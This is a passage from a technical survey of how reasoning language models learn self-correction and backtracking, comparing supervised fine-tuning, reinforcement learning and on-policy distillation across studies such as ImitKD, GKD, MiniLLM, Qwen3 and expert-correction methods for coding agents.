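SCoRe was published in 2024, just before long reasoning traces became a common source of training data. A reasoning model writes out its work at length before answering, and it often backtracks, meaning that it abandons one approach and returns to an earlier step. Training a student model to imitate these traces can greatly improve its accuracy, but the improvement does not necessarily come from learning to correct mistakes.

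*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) shows in a simplified setting that a model can learn to backtrack by copying traces if the traces include backtracking. The paper represents reasoning as a walk through a graph. W branches lead away from a fork, and one of them ends at the target. Each branch has K stages, and each stage is a pair of points connected by L parallel edges. A model that reaches a dead end has to go back through all K stages to return to the fork. At each stage, an untrained model chooses at random between one edge that continues back towards the fork and L edges that return to the dead end.

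SFT on the shortest paths doesn't help with this because those paths never go backwards, so the expected time to find the target stays proportional to W × Lᴷ. Reinforcement learning with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for length reduces it to a multiple of W × K, because the model's own failed walks lead into dead ends and it learns to leave them. With three branches (W), five parallel edges (L) and ten stages (K), W × Lᴷ is about 29 million and W × K is 30. But when Wei and Kim trained a fresh model by SFT on the reinforcement-learned model's walks, it backtracked efficiently too, so a model could learn the skill by copying once a reward had produced good examples.

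The setting makes SFT on shortest paths look worse than it would be for a language model, because nothing the walker learns about going forwards helps it go backwards. It also makes backtracking look easier to copy, because a small graph has so few dead ends that the traces can cover them all.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested in *First Try Matters* whether models learn to correct mistakes from real traces. They marked each point where a trace reached an answer and counted everything after the first answer as reflection. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on traces cut off after one to six answers, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Models trained on traces with six answers were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on traces with one. But 3.75 of those points came from better first answers, and only 0.3 from reflections that fixed wrong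 ones.

A second experiment used two traces for each of about 6,000 problems, one that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right one. As the share of correcting traces in the training data rose from none to all, the chance that the trained model followed a wrong answer with a right one hardly changed, going from 5.0% to 5.3% for the Llama model and from 4.1% to 3.6% for the Qwen model.

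Reinforcement learning did no better by this measure. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after it. First answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3. Across eight reasoning models, more than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. Both training methods therefore produce models that correct poorly after a complete answer, so this weakness cannot explain much of the gap between imitation and reinforcement learning on these problems.

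This measure misses corrections a model makes before its first answer. If a student writes "17 × 6 = 112", changes it to 102 and then answers 54, Kang and colleagues count this as a correct first answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that such local checks are more common than checks of a finished answer, averaging 19.1 per trace compared with 6.1. The corrected steps are also more likely to be right, and the final solution is more likely to use them. Some of the improvement in first answers could therefore come from better correction along the way.

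Some earlier work supports this possibility. *LogicTrack* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues in which training on wrong steps followed immediately by corrections improved reasoning. *LogicTrack* applies SFT to traces in which a formal logic solver identified the steps to revise.

But copying long solutions does not always increase backtracking. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), SFT made solutions longer but reduced backtracking frequency from 12.9 to 10.4 on correct attempts and from 31.4 to 19.9 on incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning left the overall frequency almost unchanged, but the model backtracked less on problems it failed to solve. Less backtracking can be an improvement if much of the earlier backtracking was futile, so these counts alone don't show which model was better at fixing mistakes.

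Examples of backtracking can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning (RL). *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) varied the number of backtracking steps in the SFT data used before RL. Backtracking made RL more stable and effective, and harder tasks needed more steps. The best number was zero for a simple visual puzzle task, one for the arithmetic game Countdown, and five or more for Sudoku.

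### Errors that models miss in their own text

A model may be able to correct a mistake but fail to do so because the mistake is in its own response. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by inserting the same error either into the user's message or into the beginning of the model's response. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to faulty steps in longer solutions. Tsui defined the blind spot as

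$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's response}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}.$$

The blind spot, in which models fail to correct their own mistakes but can correct the same mistakes from a user, averaged 64.5% for 14 open models that were not using extended reasoning. On school mathematics problems, these models reached the right answer 88.1% of the time when the user had made the mistake, but only 18.3% when it was in their own response. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, so the models often had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it.

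SFT on reasoning traces reduced the blind spot too. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 traces from reasoning models, over 98% of them on subjects other than mathematics. On the school problems, accuracy after an error in the model's response rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while accuracy after an error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. Both changes narrowed the gap, but most of the narrowing came from the first. Off-policy traces can therefore teach a model to look for mistakes in its own response, probably by encouraging it to use an ability it already has.

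This result is compatible with the failure of Pair-SFT. The errors Tsui tested were in the model's response, but the model had not made them. They resemble the fixed set of first attempts that the Pair-SFT model learned to correct, so they are less informative about the mistakes the trained model would make itself. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of these. That is a minimum estimate of how often they had overlooked mistakes they could have fixed, but attributing the mistakes to the user did not help in most cases.

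The blind spot is much smaller in reasoning models, and sometimes negative. Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after errors in its own response 84.3% of the time in its reasoning mode and 11.7% in its ordinary mode. Tsui also found a blind spot of 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from May 2025.

Newer models still miss many of their own mistakes. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten AI agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. After producing a complete solution, the agents checked their work 99.5% of the time. They detected 61.4% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49.4% of those, so they found and fixed only about three in ten. Luo and colleagues did not test whether the agents would catch the same mistakes when presented as someone else's work, so these figures measure unreliable checking in general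 rather than a blind spot for their own mistakes.

Even so, revision helped these agents far more than it helped the mathematics models. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the final one, whereas reflection added only 1.4 to 3.5 points in Kang and colleagues' tests. The most likely reason is that a computer returns error messages and test results, so an agent does not have to find its mistakes by reasoning alone.

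Luo and colleagues also found a form of SFT on corrected mistakes that worked. A student model wrote a complete solution, then a stronger teacher took over where the student stopped, checked the work and fixed it if necessary. They kept the attempts that ended successfully and trained the student only on the teacher's part. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, three students trained this way scored 4.5 to 8.6 points higher than students trained on solutions the teacher had written from start to finish.

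Both methods used the same teacher, tasks and number of examples, and neither trained the student directly on a reward, although success determined which examples were kept. The student learned more from corrections of its own work than from the teacher's complete solutions, which supports the data-source explanation. However, the comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Luo and colleagues instructed the teacher to check the student's solution and trained the student only on the checking and repair, not on writing the initial solution.

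## What happens if the student writes and the expert corrects?

Luo and colleagues had a teacher check and repair each solution after the student finished it. In on-policy distillation, the teacher instead gives feedback on every token the student writes. The student is still trained only to match the teacher, with no signal about whether its answer is correct, so the method is a fairly direct test of the data-source explanation.

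### Scoring every token

DAgger needs an expert to label each state the learner reaches. A language model can do this cheaply, because it can compute the probability of every token in an existing text in a single pass, without writing anything. Thinking Machines trains the student in four steps:

1. The student writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the training program records the probability it gave to each token it chose.
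2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given to each of those tokens after the same prefix.
3. The program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The difference is the token's score.
4. A policy-gradient update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The updated student then writes the next batch.

Write π_T for the teacher, π_θ for the student and s_t for the prefix before token t. Subtracting two logarithms gives the logarithm of a ratio, so the score of token t is

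$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

This score replaces the advantage that GRPO computes from outcome rewards. Many reinforcement learning programs already penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, so switching to on-policy distillation can take a one-line change that makes the teacher the reference model.

Suppose the student again writes "17 × 6 = 112, and 112 − 48 = 64". The table shows four tokens from this answer, with invented probabilities.

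| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "112" after "17 × 6 =" | 0.50 | 0.01 | −3.91 |
| "112" after "and" | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
| "48" after "112 −" | 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| "64" after "112 − 48 =" | 0.80 | 0.98 | +0.20 |

Almost the whole penalty falls on the faulty multiplication, whereas an outcome reward would penalize all four tokens equally. The second "112" gets a small penalty because the teacher would sometimes go back and check the product. The last token gets a positive score even though 64 is the wrong answer, because 112 − 48 is 64.

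Thinking Machines shows the same pattern in a real response. A 4-billion-parameter student was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan, and it treated the question as pure arithmetic. A much larger teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

The score also depends on which token the student happens to write. At the first step, "102" would have scored +0.68. The average score over the student's possible choices is the negative of the reverse KL from the first section, so training on these scores reduces reverse KL at the prefixes the student visits.

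### Why each token ignores the later ones

Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with its consequences as well. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much they count:

$$G_t = A_t + \gamma A_{t+1} + \gamma^2 A_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Thinking Machines sets γ to zero, so the update for a token uses only that token's score. With γ = 1 and only the four tokens in the table, the second "112" would have a total of −0.41 + 0.01 + 0.20, or about −0.19, because it would also get credit for the correct subtraction that follows.

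With a discount of zero (γ = 0), training can fail to correct a bad choice of method. Suppose the student can multiply 17 by 6 directly or split the product into 10 × 6 and 7 × 6. Teacher and student both choose each method half the time, so the choice itself scores zero. But the student often makes an error when it multiplies directly and never when it splits the product. Each error counts only against the token where it occurs, so the student doesn't learn to prefer splitting. With γ = 1, the later penalty would also count against the choice to multiply directly. DAgger has the same weakness. It disappears if the student can learn to match the teacher everywhere, because the student then has no later errors to avoid.

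In return, the update is less noisy, since it depends on one score instead of a sum over thousands. The student also doesn't have to finish its response, so it can train on short or partial rollouts. Thinking Machines considers a positive discount more correct mathematically but found that it didn't improve results. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) tries a middle option by adding guidance from the near future on short stretches of text where the loss is high. This makes training take 1.41 times as long as the standard method.

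The student can learn from the scores only about tokens it writes. If it never writes "102", it never receives the +0.68. Most recipes therefore begin with ordinary training on the teacher's answers. In *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance*, a 4-billion-parameter student first learns from 20,000 solutions the teacher wrote, then writes four responses to each of 50,000 other prompts. Because of this initial training, almost every result below shows what on-policy data adds to off-policy data, rather than what it achieves alone.

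### ImitKD: translations with a teacher's corrections

In 2016 Kim and Rush introduced sequence-level distillation, in which a student trains on complete outputs written by a teacher. In *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (2020), Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues pointed out that this is behaviour cloning and proposed ImitKD, a version of DAgger, instead. In ImitKD, the student writes a growing share of the training translations, and the teacher supplies the next token after every prefix.

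They first checked that the teacher could help when it started from the student's prefixes. On German-to-English translation, the student alone scored 28.6 BLEU and the teacher alone 33.8. When the teacher completed translations that the student had begun, the score was 31.4. The teacher could still write well after a weaker model's opening, although part of the improvement over the student alone must come simply from the teacher writing the rest of the sentence.

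Lin and colleagues then varied who wrote the prefixes and how much the student learned at each one. The table gives BLEU scores for one of their students, a small recurrent network whose teacher scored 34.4.

| Who wrote the training prefixes | Target is a single token | Target is the teacher's full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Human translators | 30.0 | 34.2 |
| Teacher | 33.0 | 34.3 |
| Student and human translators, mixed | 34.1 | 34.8 |

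Switching from the teacher's prefixes to the mixture with the student's prefixes added 1.1 points when the target was one token and 0.5 when it was the full distribution. Switching the target from one token to the full distribution added slightly more, 1.3 points on the teacher's prefixes and 0.7 on the mixture. On human prefixes, the change in target made a difference of 4.2 points, but there the single token came from the human translator, so the expert changed too. In this experiment, the student's own prefixes helped, but using the full distribution achieved most of the same improvement without them.

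ImitKD also did better relative to cloning when there was less data. On English-to-German translation with 4.5 million sentence pairs, cloning the teacher scored 24.9, while two versions of ImitKD scored 24.6 and 25.3. With 25 times less data, cloning scored 17.1 and the two versions scored 17.8 and 18.6. This fits the theory of Foster and colleagues, in which enough demonstrations make interaction unnecessary. But in the German-to-English experiment, ImitKD's advantage was largest for long sentences, as we would expect if errors compound.

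ImitKD worked even when the student's translations were slightly out of date. Generating a pool of them every two to eight updates, instead of after every update, sped up training without hurting the final model.

### GKD: the student writes everything

ImitKD mixed the student's text with a fixed dataset. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when the student writes all of the training text. Their framework, Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), lets them vary the share of text the student writes and the measure of its disagreement with the teacher. They set the share to zero, a half or one. The measure can be forward KL, reverse KL or a measure between the two. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million to 800 million. All the students had already been through SFT.

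Varying only the share of training data generated by the student, with the same teacher and loss, is close to an ideal test of the data source. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training only on the student's solutions worked better than training on a fixed set of solutions or a mixture of the two. Once the student generated more than a quarter of the data, accuracy generally rose with its share. Averaged over student sizes, the improvement over the starting model from on-policy training was 1.9 times that from earlier distillation methods on arithmetic, 2.1 times on summarization and 1.7 times on translation.

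The student also needed fewer prompts. On-policy training with 5% of the news articles in a summarization dataset, and no human summaries, did better than ImitKD or ordinary distillation with the whole dataset. Some of the benefit may come from variety rather than from who wrote the text, because a fixed dataset offers the same summary each time an article comes up, while the student can write a new one. A teacher that kept writing new summaries might have provided that variety too.

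The source of the text mattered more consistently than the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL, the usual loss for cloning a teacher, worked well on the student's own solutions to GSM8K problems, but reverse KL did much better on general instruction following. Agarwal and colleagues also combined the distillation loss with a reward for summaries that agreed with the source article, and the student's summaries became more factually consistent than the teacher's.

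### MiniLLM: counting the later tokens

Also in June 2023, *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presented a method that minimizes the reverse KL over whole responses. Each token's update includes the scores of all the tokens after it, which corresponds to a discount factor of one. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) groups this method and the one from Thinking Machines with other work that treats distillation as a reinforcement learning problem.

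Counting later tokens caused three problems:

- **Noise.** A sum of many scores varies a lot from one rollout to the next. Gu and colleagues reduced the noise by calculating the expected score of the current token exactly, over the whole vocabulary, and leaving only the later terms to sampling.
- **Empty responses.** The average score at any prefix is zero or negative, so a student can limit its losses by stopping early. Their solution was to divide the sum of the later scores by the number of remaining tokens. With a discount of zero this incentive doesn't arise, because the decision to stop depends only on how likely the teacher was to stop there.
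- **Repetition.** Small students sometimes wrote the same phrase over and over, and the teacher gave this text high probabilities. To suppress it, the program sampled each token from a mixture with 20% weight on the teacher and 80% on the student.

Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns the text high probability. The repeated phrases show that a teacher can also assign high probability to strange text, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the text is good.

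Gu and colleagues compared MiniLLM against three other methods: SFT on human answers, SFT on the teacher's answers, and training on the teacher's token probabilities over a fixed dataset. GPT-4 graded each student's responses relative to reference answers. On one test set, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 76.4 with MiniLLM and 73.0, 73.6 and 73.7 with the other methods, in the order listed. Its 13-billion-parameter teacher scored 79.0.

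Among the OPT family of models, the advantage was larger for smaller students. With a 13-billion-parameter teacher, MiniLLM beat the best alternative by 8.0 points for a student with 1.3 billion parameters, 2.7 points for one with 2.7 billion and 1.2 points for one with 6.7 billion. The lead also shrank as students got larger on the other two test sets that GPT-4 graded. This may be because a small student cannot copy everything the teacher does, so it benefits more from training on what it can write. But the GPT-2 students did not follow this pattern.

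This comparison is weaker evidence about the data source than GKD's, because MiniLLM also changes the KL direction. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, reverse KL did much better than forward KL on instruction following, the task Gu and colleagues also studied. Some of MiniLLM's advantage may therefore come from the loss.

### Qwen3: a tenth of the cost of reinforcement learning

These early studies compared on-policy distillation with other kinds of imitation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared it with reinforcement learning. Both training runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from a teacher's answers, and both used only mathematics and programming prompts. The figures in brackets are Pass@64.

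| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% (90.0%) | 42.8% (83.3%) | 42.0% | 55.6% | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% (90.0%) | 55.5% (83.3%) | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% (93.3%) | 65.5% (86.7%) | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning on all three, with about a tenth of the GPU hours. On AIME 2024, it gained 19.4 points, while reinforcement learning gained 12.6. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond suggests that the benefit extended beyond the subjects of the training prompts.

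The data-source explanation predicted that on-policy distillation would close most of the gap without an outcome reward, and in this comparison it more than closed the gap. But the student in the distillation run had a stronger model's judgement of every token, while the other student had to discover good solutions by trial and error. Qwen's large models had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which raised the largest one from 70.1% to 85.1% on AIME 2024. The 1,800 GPU hours don't include that training. The result shows that a student can acquire a teacher's skills by imitation on its own prefixes, but a reward helped to produce those skills in the teacher.

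Comparing the third row with the first isn't a controlled test of the data source either, because the student in the third row had more training. The table has no run that spent another 1,800 GPU hours on the teacher's answers.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also takes the higher Pass@64 as a sign that distillation expanded what the student could solve, whereas reinforcement learning did not. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the rises from 90.0% to 93.3% and from 83.3% to 86.7% each represent one more problem solved. The difference in single-attempt accuracy is much stronger evidence.

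### The replication and its costs

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment in 2025 with public tools and added an estimate for the missing comparison. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to 400,000 prompts, after which the student scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 steps, using roughly 77,000 prompts with four responses each.

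The second stage used Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-8B is a finished model of the same size as the student, so the student had the capacity to match it. This makes it less likely that on-policy data helped mainly by sparing a small model from imitating things it couldn't represent.

Thinking Machines extended the trend from the first stage to estimate what more off-policy data would have achieved. Accuracy had risen in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts, and the student would reach 70% at about 2 million prompts if the trend continued. On-policy distillation needed 9 times less computation than this hypothetical run if the teacher's answers already exist, and 30 times less if the computation for generating them is included.

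Both figures cover only the second stage. If the first 400,000 prompts are counted for both methods, the published numbers imply a saving of about 3.4 to 4.4 times. Neither version counts the training of the teacher. The saving is also uncertain because nobody ran the larger SFT experiment, and a small change in the slope of a logarithmic trend can considerably change the predicted number of prompts.

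Off-policy training can also exceed 70%. Thinking Machines mentions that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, another model of this size, reached 86% through large-scale training on a teacher's answers. In this setting, the source of the data affected how much training the student needed to reach a given level, but it did not limit the student to 60 or 70%.

Developers were still using the method in 2026. The language model Nemotron-Cascade 2 was post-trained with both reinforcement learning and "multi-domain on-policy distillation", according to the title of its report, which *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) cites. In June 2026 Thinking Machines updated its public recipe to use newer models, with Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher and its own base version as the student.

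### Expert corrections for agents

If errors compound, on-policy data should help most on long tasks with tools. An agent that repairs software may take 80 turns. In each turn, it reads a file, edits code or runs a command, then sees the result. Its mistakes affect both the files on the computer and the text it continues from.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, first measured how far a student diverges from its expert on such tasks. They used an embedding model to convert the history of each attempt into a list of numbers, and compared the student's histories with the expert's at every turn. The distance fell slightly over the first ten turns, rose sharply until about turn 30 and then kept rising, even though the students had already trained to imitate the expert. The expert's own attempts stayed close to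 one another, so random variation between attempts doesn't explain the growing distance. But a large distance doesn't necessarily mean the student made a mistake, because it may have worked in a different, equally good way.

Their remedy is to let the student begin and the expert finish:

1. Choose a turn between 0 and 30 at random.
2. Let the student work on the bug until that turn.
3. Hand the task to the expert, with the full history rewritten in the expert's usual format. Nothing tells the expert that another model took the earlier turns.
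4. Let the expert finish, and keep the attempt only if the repaired program passes its tests. Discard attempts in which the student finished before the handover, and attempts with long repetitive stretches.
5. Fine-tune the student on the expert's turns, using its own earlier turns only as context.

AggreVaTe has a similar handover at a random step, but it trains on the cost of what follows. Here the student trains on the expert's actions, and the tests only filter the data. Unlike in DAgger, the expert finishes the task, so the result can be tested. However, only the first turn after the handover has a history written entirely by the student. After that, the expert increasingly works in situations it created itself, so the method loses DAgger's guarantee.

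In the main experiment, the student was a 32-billion-parameter model already trained on 2,000 attempts by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows how many problems the student solved after further training, out of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

| Additional training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 full expert attempts | 34.4% |
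| 3,000 full expert attempts | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert attempts | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert attempts | 40.0% |

With about the same number of examples, the student trained on the mixture containing corrections solved 23 more problems than the one trained by plain cloning, a relative improvement of 13%. With a 7-billion-parameter student and a different expert, the relative improvement was 14%. Both methods used the same filters, so the tests alone can't explain the difference.

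The evidence is still modest. The 4.6-point difference would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 points if the two scores were independent samples, and the expert's full attempts and the corrections came from partly different problems. Lauffer and colleagues also tested another 32-billion-parameter model, which had trained only on full expert attempts. It solved 36.4% of the problems in their tests, but its developers had reported 40.2%, slightly more than the best model in the table. Differences in test set-up can therefore affect scores by about as much as the corrections did.

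In other experiments, on-policy prefixes helped only when a better model chose what to do next, and the student's own actions were not good targets even when the attempt succeeded. When the 32-billion-parameter student also trained on its own turns within the corrected attempts, it solved only 31.8% of the problems, losing almost all of the improvement. Training it on its own complete attempts made it much worse, even after filters had removed the failures. The 7-billion-parameter student gained little or nothing from its own attempts.

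Successful attempts can contain bad habits because some bugs are easy enough to fix despite them. Without the filter for repetition, the larger student scored 36.4% instead of 40.0%. On SWE-bench Lite, a related set of problems, the smaller student scored 11% instead of 17%, below the 13.3% it had scored before this training.

If the benefit comes from learning to recover from the student's own mistakes, later handovers should help more, because the student has had more time to go wrong. Lauffer and colleagues grouped the corrections by the turn at which the expert took over, then trained on an equally large sample from each group, mixed with the same number of full expert attempts. The student solved 31.0% of the problems after training with handovers at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% with turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% with turns 16 to 30. The scores rose with later handovers, as predicted, but the highest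 and lowest differ by only eight problems, and all three are close to the starting model's 31.2%.

The remaining failures don't show a clear improvement in recovery either. GPT-5 classified the unsuccessful attempts, including those in which the student never submitted a repair. The student was stuck in a loop in 58.0% of these failures before the additional training, 50.0% after training on 3,000 full expert attempts, and 53.7% after training on the best mixture with corrections. If the corrections had mainly taught the student to escape its own dead ends, loops should have become rarer than after plain cloning.

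Lauffer and colleagues collected corrections only once for each student, so the prefixes became less on-policy as training went on. They suggest repeating the process with the updated student, as DAgger does. Luo and colleagues' 2026 method is a close successor that hands over later, and its gains over full teacher solutions are similar in size. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also cites the expert-corrections method. None of the agent experiments described here varied task length while keeping difficulty fixed, so they don't show whether the benefit grows with the horizon, as the theory predicts.

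## When data source and training signal are varied separately, which matters more?

On-policy distillation usually differs from ordinary imitation in two ways: the student writes the training text, and the loss is reverse KL instead of forward KL. Gu and colleagues changed both in MiniLLM, so its advantage could have come from either change. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues separated the two by training students on every combination of prefix source (teacher or student) and KL direction (forward or reverse).

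### Why the two choices usually go together

The usual pairing comes from measuring the divergence between whole responses. Write p for the teacher, q for the student and s_t for the prompt plus all the tokens before token t. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the KL between whole responses splits into one term per token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim p}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s_t))\big],$$

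$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim q}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid s_t))\big].$$

Forward KL averages over the teacher's responses, so the prefixes also come from the teacher. With reverse KL, both come from the student.

Training can use either forward or reverse KL at any prefix, but a crossed pair, such as student prefixes with forward KL, doesn't add up to a whole-response KL. In practice, training with the standard pair of student prefixes and reverse KL doesn't exactly optimize the whole-response KL either. Piskorz and colleagues explain that training treats the sampled prefixes as fixed, so the update ignores how a change in the student's policy would alter its later prefixes. Thinking Machines ignores the same effect by using a discount of zero.

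The two directions also produce different updates. At a prefix s, with v for the next token, the gradients are

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[\nabla \log q(v\mid s)\big],$$

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim q}\big[(\log p(v\mid s)-\log q(v\mid s))\,\nabla \log q(v\mid s)\big].$$

The forward-KL gradient is the SFT gradient with the teacher's full distribution as the target, and the reverse-KL gradient is the policy-gradient update already described. With teacher prefixes, forward KL is therefore behaviour cloning, while reverse KL resembles offline reinforcement learning because the states come from a fixed dataset. With student prefixes, forward KL is a version of DAgger, and reverse KL is standard on-policy distillation. The crossed pairs were not entirely new, since Agarwal and colleagues had already used forward KL to train students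 on the students' own solutions.

Because both KLs only measure agreement with the teacher, the experiment cannot by itself show what an outcome reward would add.

### Four kinds of student

The teachers were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the student was Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Every run used the same mathematics problems, the same learning rate, and 1,000 steps of 32 responses each. Short runs trained on only the first 128 tokens of each response, and long runs on up to 4,096. The researchers then tested each student on GSM8K, MATH500, AMC23 and AIME 2024, allowing up to 8,192 tokens per answer. Finally, they trained each student for another 1,000 steps with GRPO and a reward for correct answers.

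The table shows Avg@k averaged over the four benchmarks and the two teachers, calculated from the published scores.

| Prefixes | KL | 128 tokens | Then GRPO | 4,096 tokens | Then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Forward | 30.73 | 33.81 | 31.73 | 33.46 |
| Teacher | Reverse | 32.79 | 31.79 | 33.42 | 30.44 |
| Student | Forward | 29.16 | 32.24 | 35.76 | 34.60 |
| Student | Reverse | 34.48 | 33.41 | 36.49 | 29.68 |

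Before GRPO, switching from teacher to student prefixes raised accuracy by 1.80 points on average, and switching from forward to reverse KL raised it by 2.45. Which mattered more depended on length. After training on 128 tokens, prefix source changed accuracy by only 0.06 points and KL direction by 3.68. After training on 4,096 tokens, prefix source changed accuracy by 3.55 points and KL direction by 1.21.

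The figure of 0.06 combines two opposite effects. At 128 tokens, student prefixes lowered scores by 1.6 points with forward KL and raised them by 1.7 with reverse KL. At 4,096 tokens, they raised scores with both, by 4.0 and 3.1 points respectively. On GSM8K, MATH500 and AMC23, student prefixes gave better results in all 12 matched comparisons at 4,096 tokens. They made no difference on AIME, but the students got fewer than 3% of those answers right, so that result is weak evidence.

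### Does the effect of length come from compounding errors?

The results fit the compounding-error argument. Early in a response, the student has had little chance to depart from what the teacher might have written, so it matters less whose prefixes the loss uses. Consistent with this, training on more tokens per response helped more with student prefixes. Going from 128 to 4,096 tokens added 6.6 points with forward KL and 2.0 with reverse KL, compared with only 1.0 and 0.6 with teacher prefixes.

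But the experiment varied how much of each response the loss covered, not the length of the task. All the students answered the same test problems under the same limit. The short runs gave no training on the later part of a solution, whoever wrote the prefixes, and the long runs trained on up to 32 times as many tokens. Two lengths are also too few to show whether the advantage of student prefixes keeps growing, let alone whether it grows linearly or quadratically.

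The student's small size also limits the conclusion. Foster and colleagues' theorem assumes that the student can represent the teacher, but the 0.6-billion-parameter student here probably can't. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that when a student can't represent its teacher, longer responses can amplify the unavoidable error. A student closer in size to its teacher might therefore benefit less from writing its own prefixes.

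Piskorz and colleagues also varied the same two choices separately and found no consistent advantage for student prefixes. In their main experiments, they trained 1-billion-parameter Llama students on scientific, medical and arithmetic problems, with three random seeds per configuration. The best configuration averaged 72% with student prefixes and 73% with teacher prefixes. KL direction mattered more, but forward KL did better, scoring 71 to 73% in every configuration, while reverse KL ranged from 35 to 72%. They report that their main conclusions also held for tasks that need longer reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with a simple effect of length. Student prefixes did help, with either KL direction, on versions of the arithmetic game Countdown that were harder than those in training.

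The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement about reverse KL. Piskorz and colleagues used rates 20 to 100 times as high as those of Zhao, Xin and colleagues, and reverse KL was far more sensitive to the rate than forward KL. The gradients suggest a reason. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each token a raw score, or logit. Forward KL changes the logit of token v in proportion to q(v) − p(v), which always lies between −1 and 1. For reverse KL, the corresponding quantity is

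$$q(v)\Big[\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big].$$

Suppose that after "17 × 6 =" the teacher gives "102" a probability of 0.99 and "112" a probability of 0.01. If the student gives each 0.5, forward KL pushes "102" up with a strength of 0.49, and reverse KL with a strength of 1.15. If the student gives "102" only 0.001, the strength is 0.99 for forward KL and 0.01 for reverse KL. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so it barely corrects a mistake when the student gives the wrong token nearly all the probability. Its updates therefore vary more from prefix to prefix, which may be why its results also depended more on who wrote the prefixes.

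### Certainty, long answers and later reinforcement learning

In Zhao, Xin and colleagues' experiment, reverse KL raised the students' accuracy on single attempts but concentrated their probability on too few tokens. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5, and 0.06 when one has 0.99 and the other 0.01. In the 4,096-token runs, reverse KL drove entropy close to zero. Reverse KL scored lower than forward KL on pass@k, which rewards varied attempts, in all four matched comparisons, by an average of 1.4 points.

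These students also stopped ending their answers. With student prefixes and reverse KL, responses averaged at least 8,166 tokens on every benchmark, just under the limit of 8,192. About 70% of the answers on GSM8K were still correct, so the students must often have solved the problem and then kept writing. With forward KL, answers on GSM8K were shorter but sometimes still long. Two of the four long-run students averaged about 600 tokens, and the others averaged 3,095 and 4,807.

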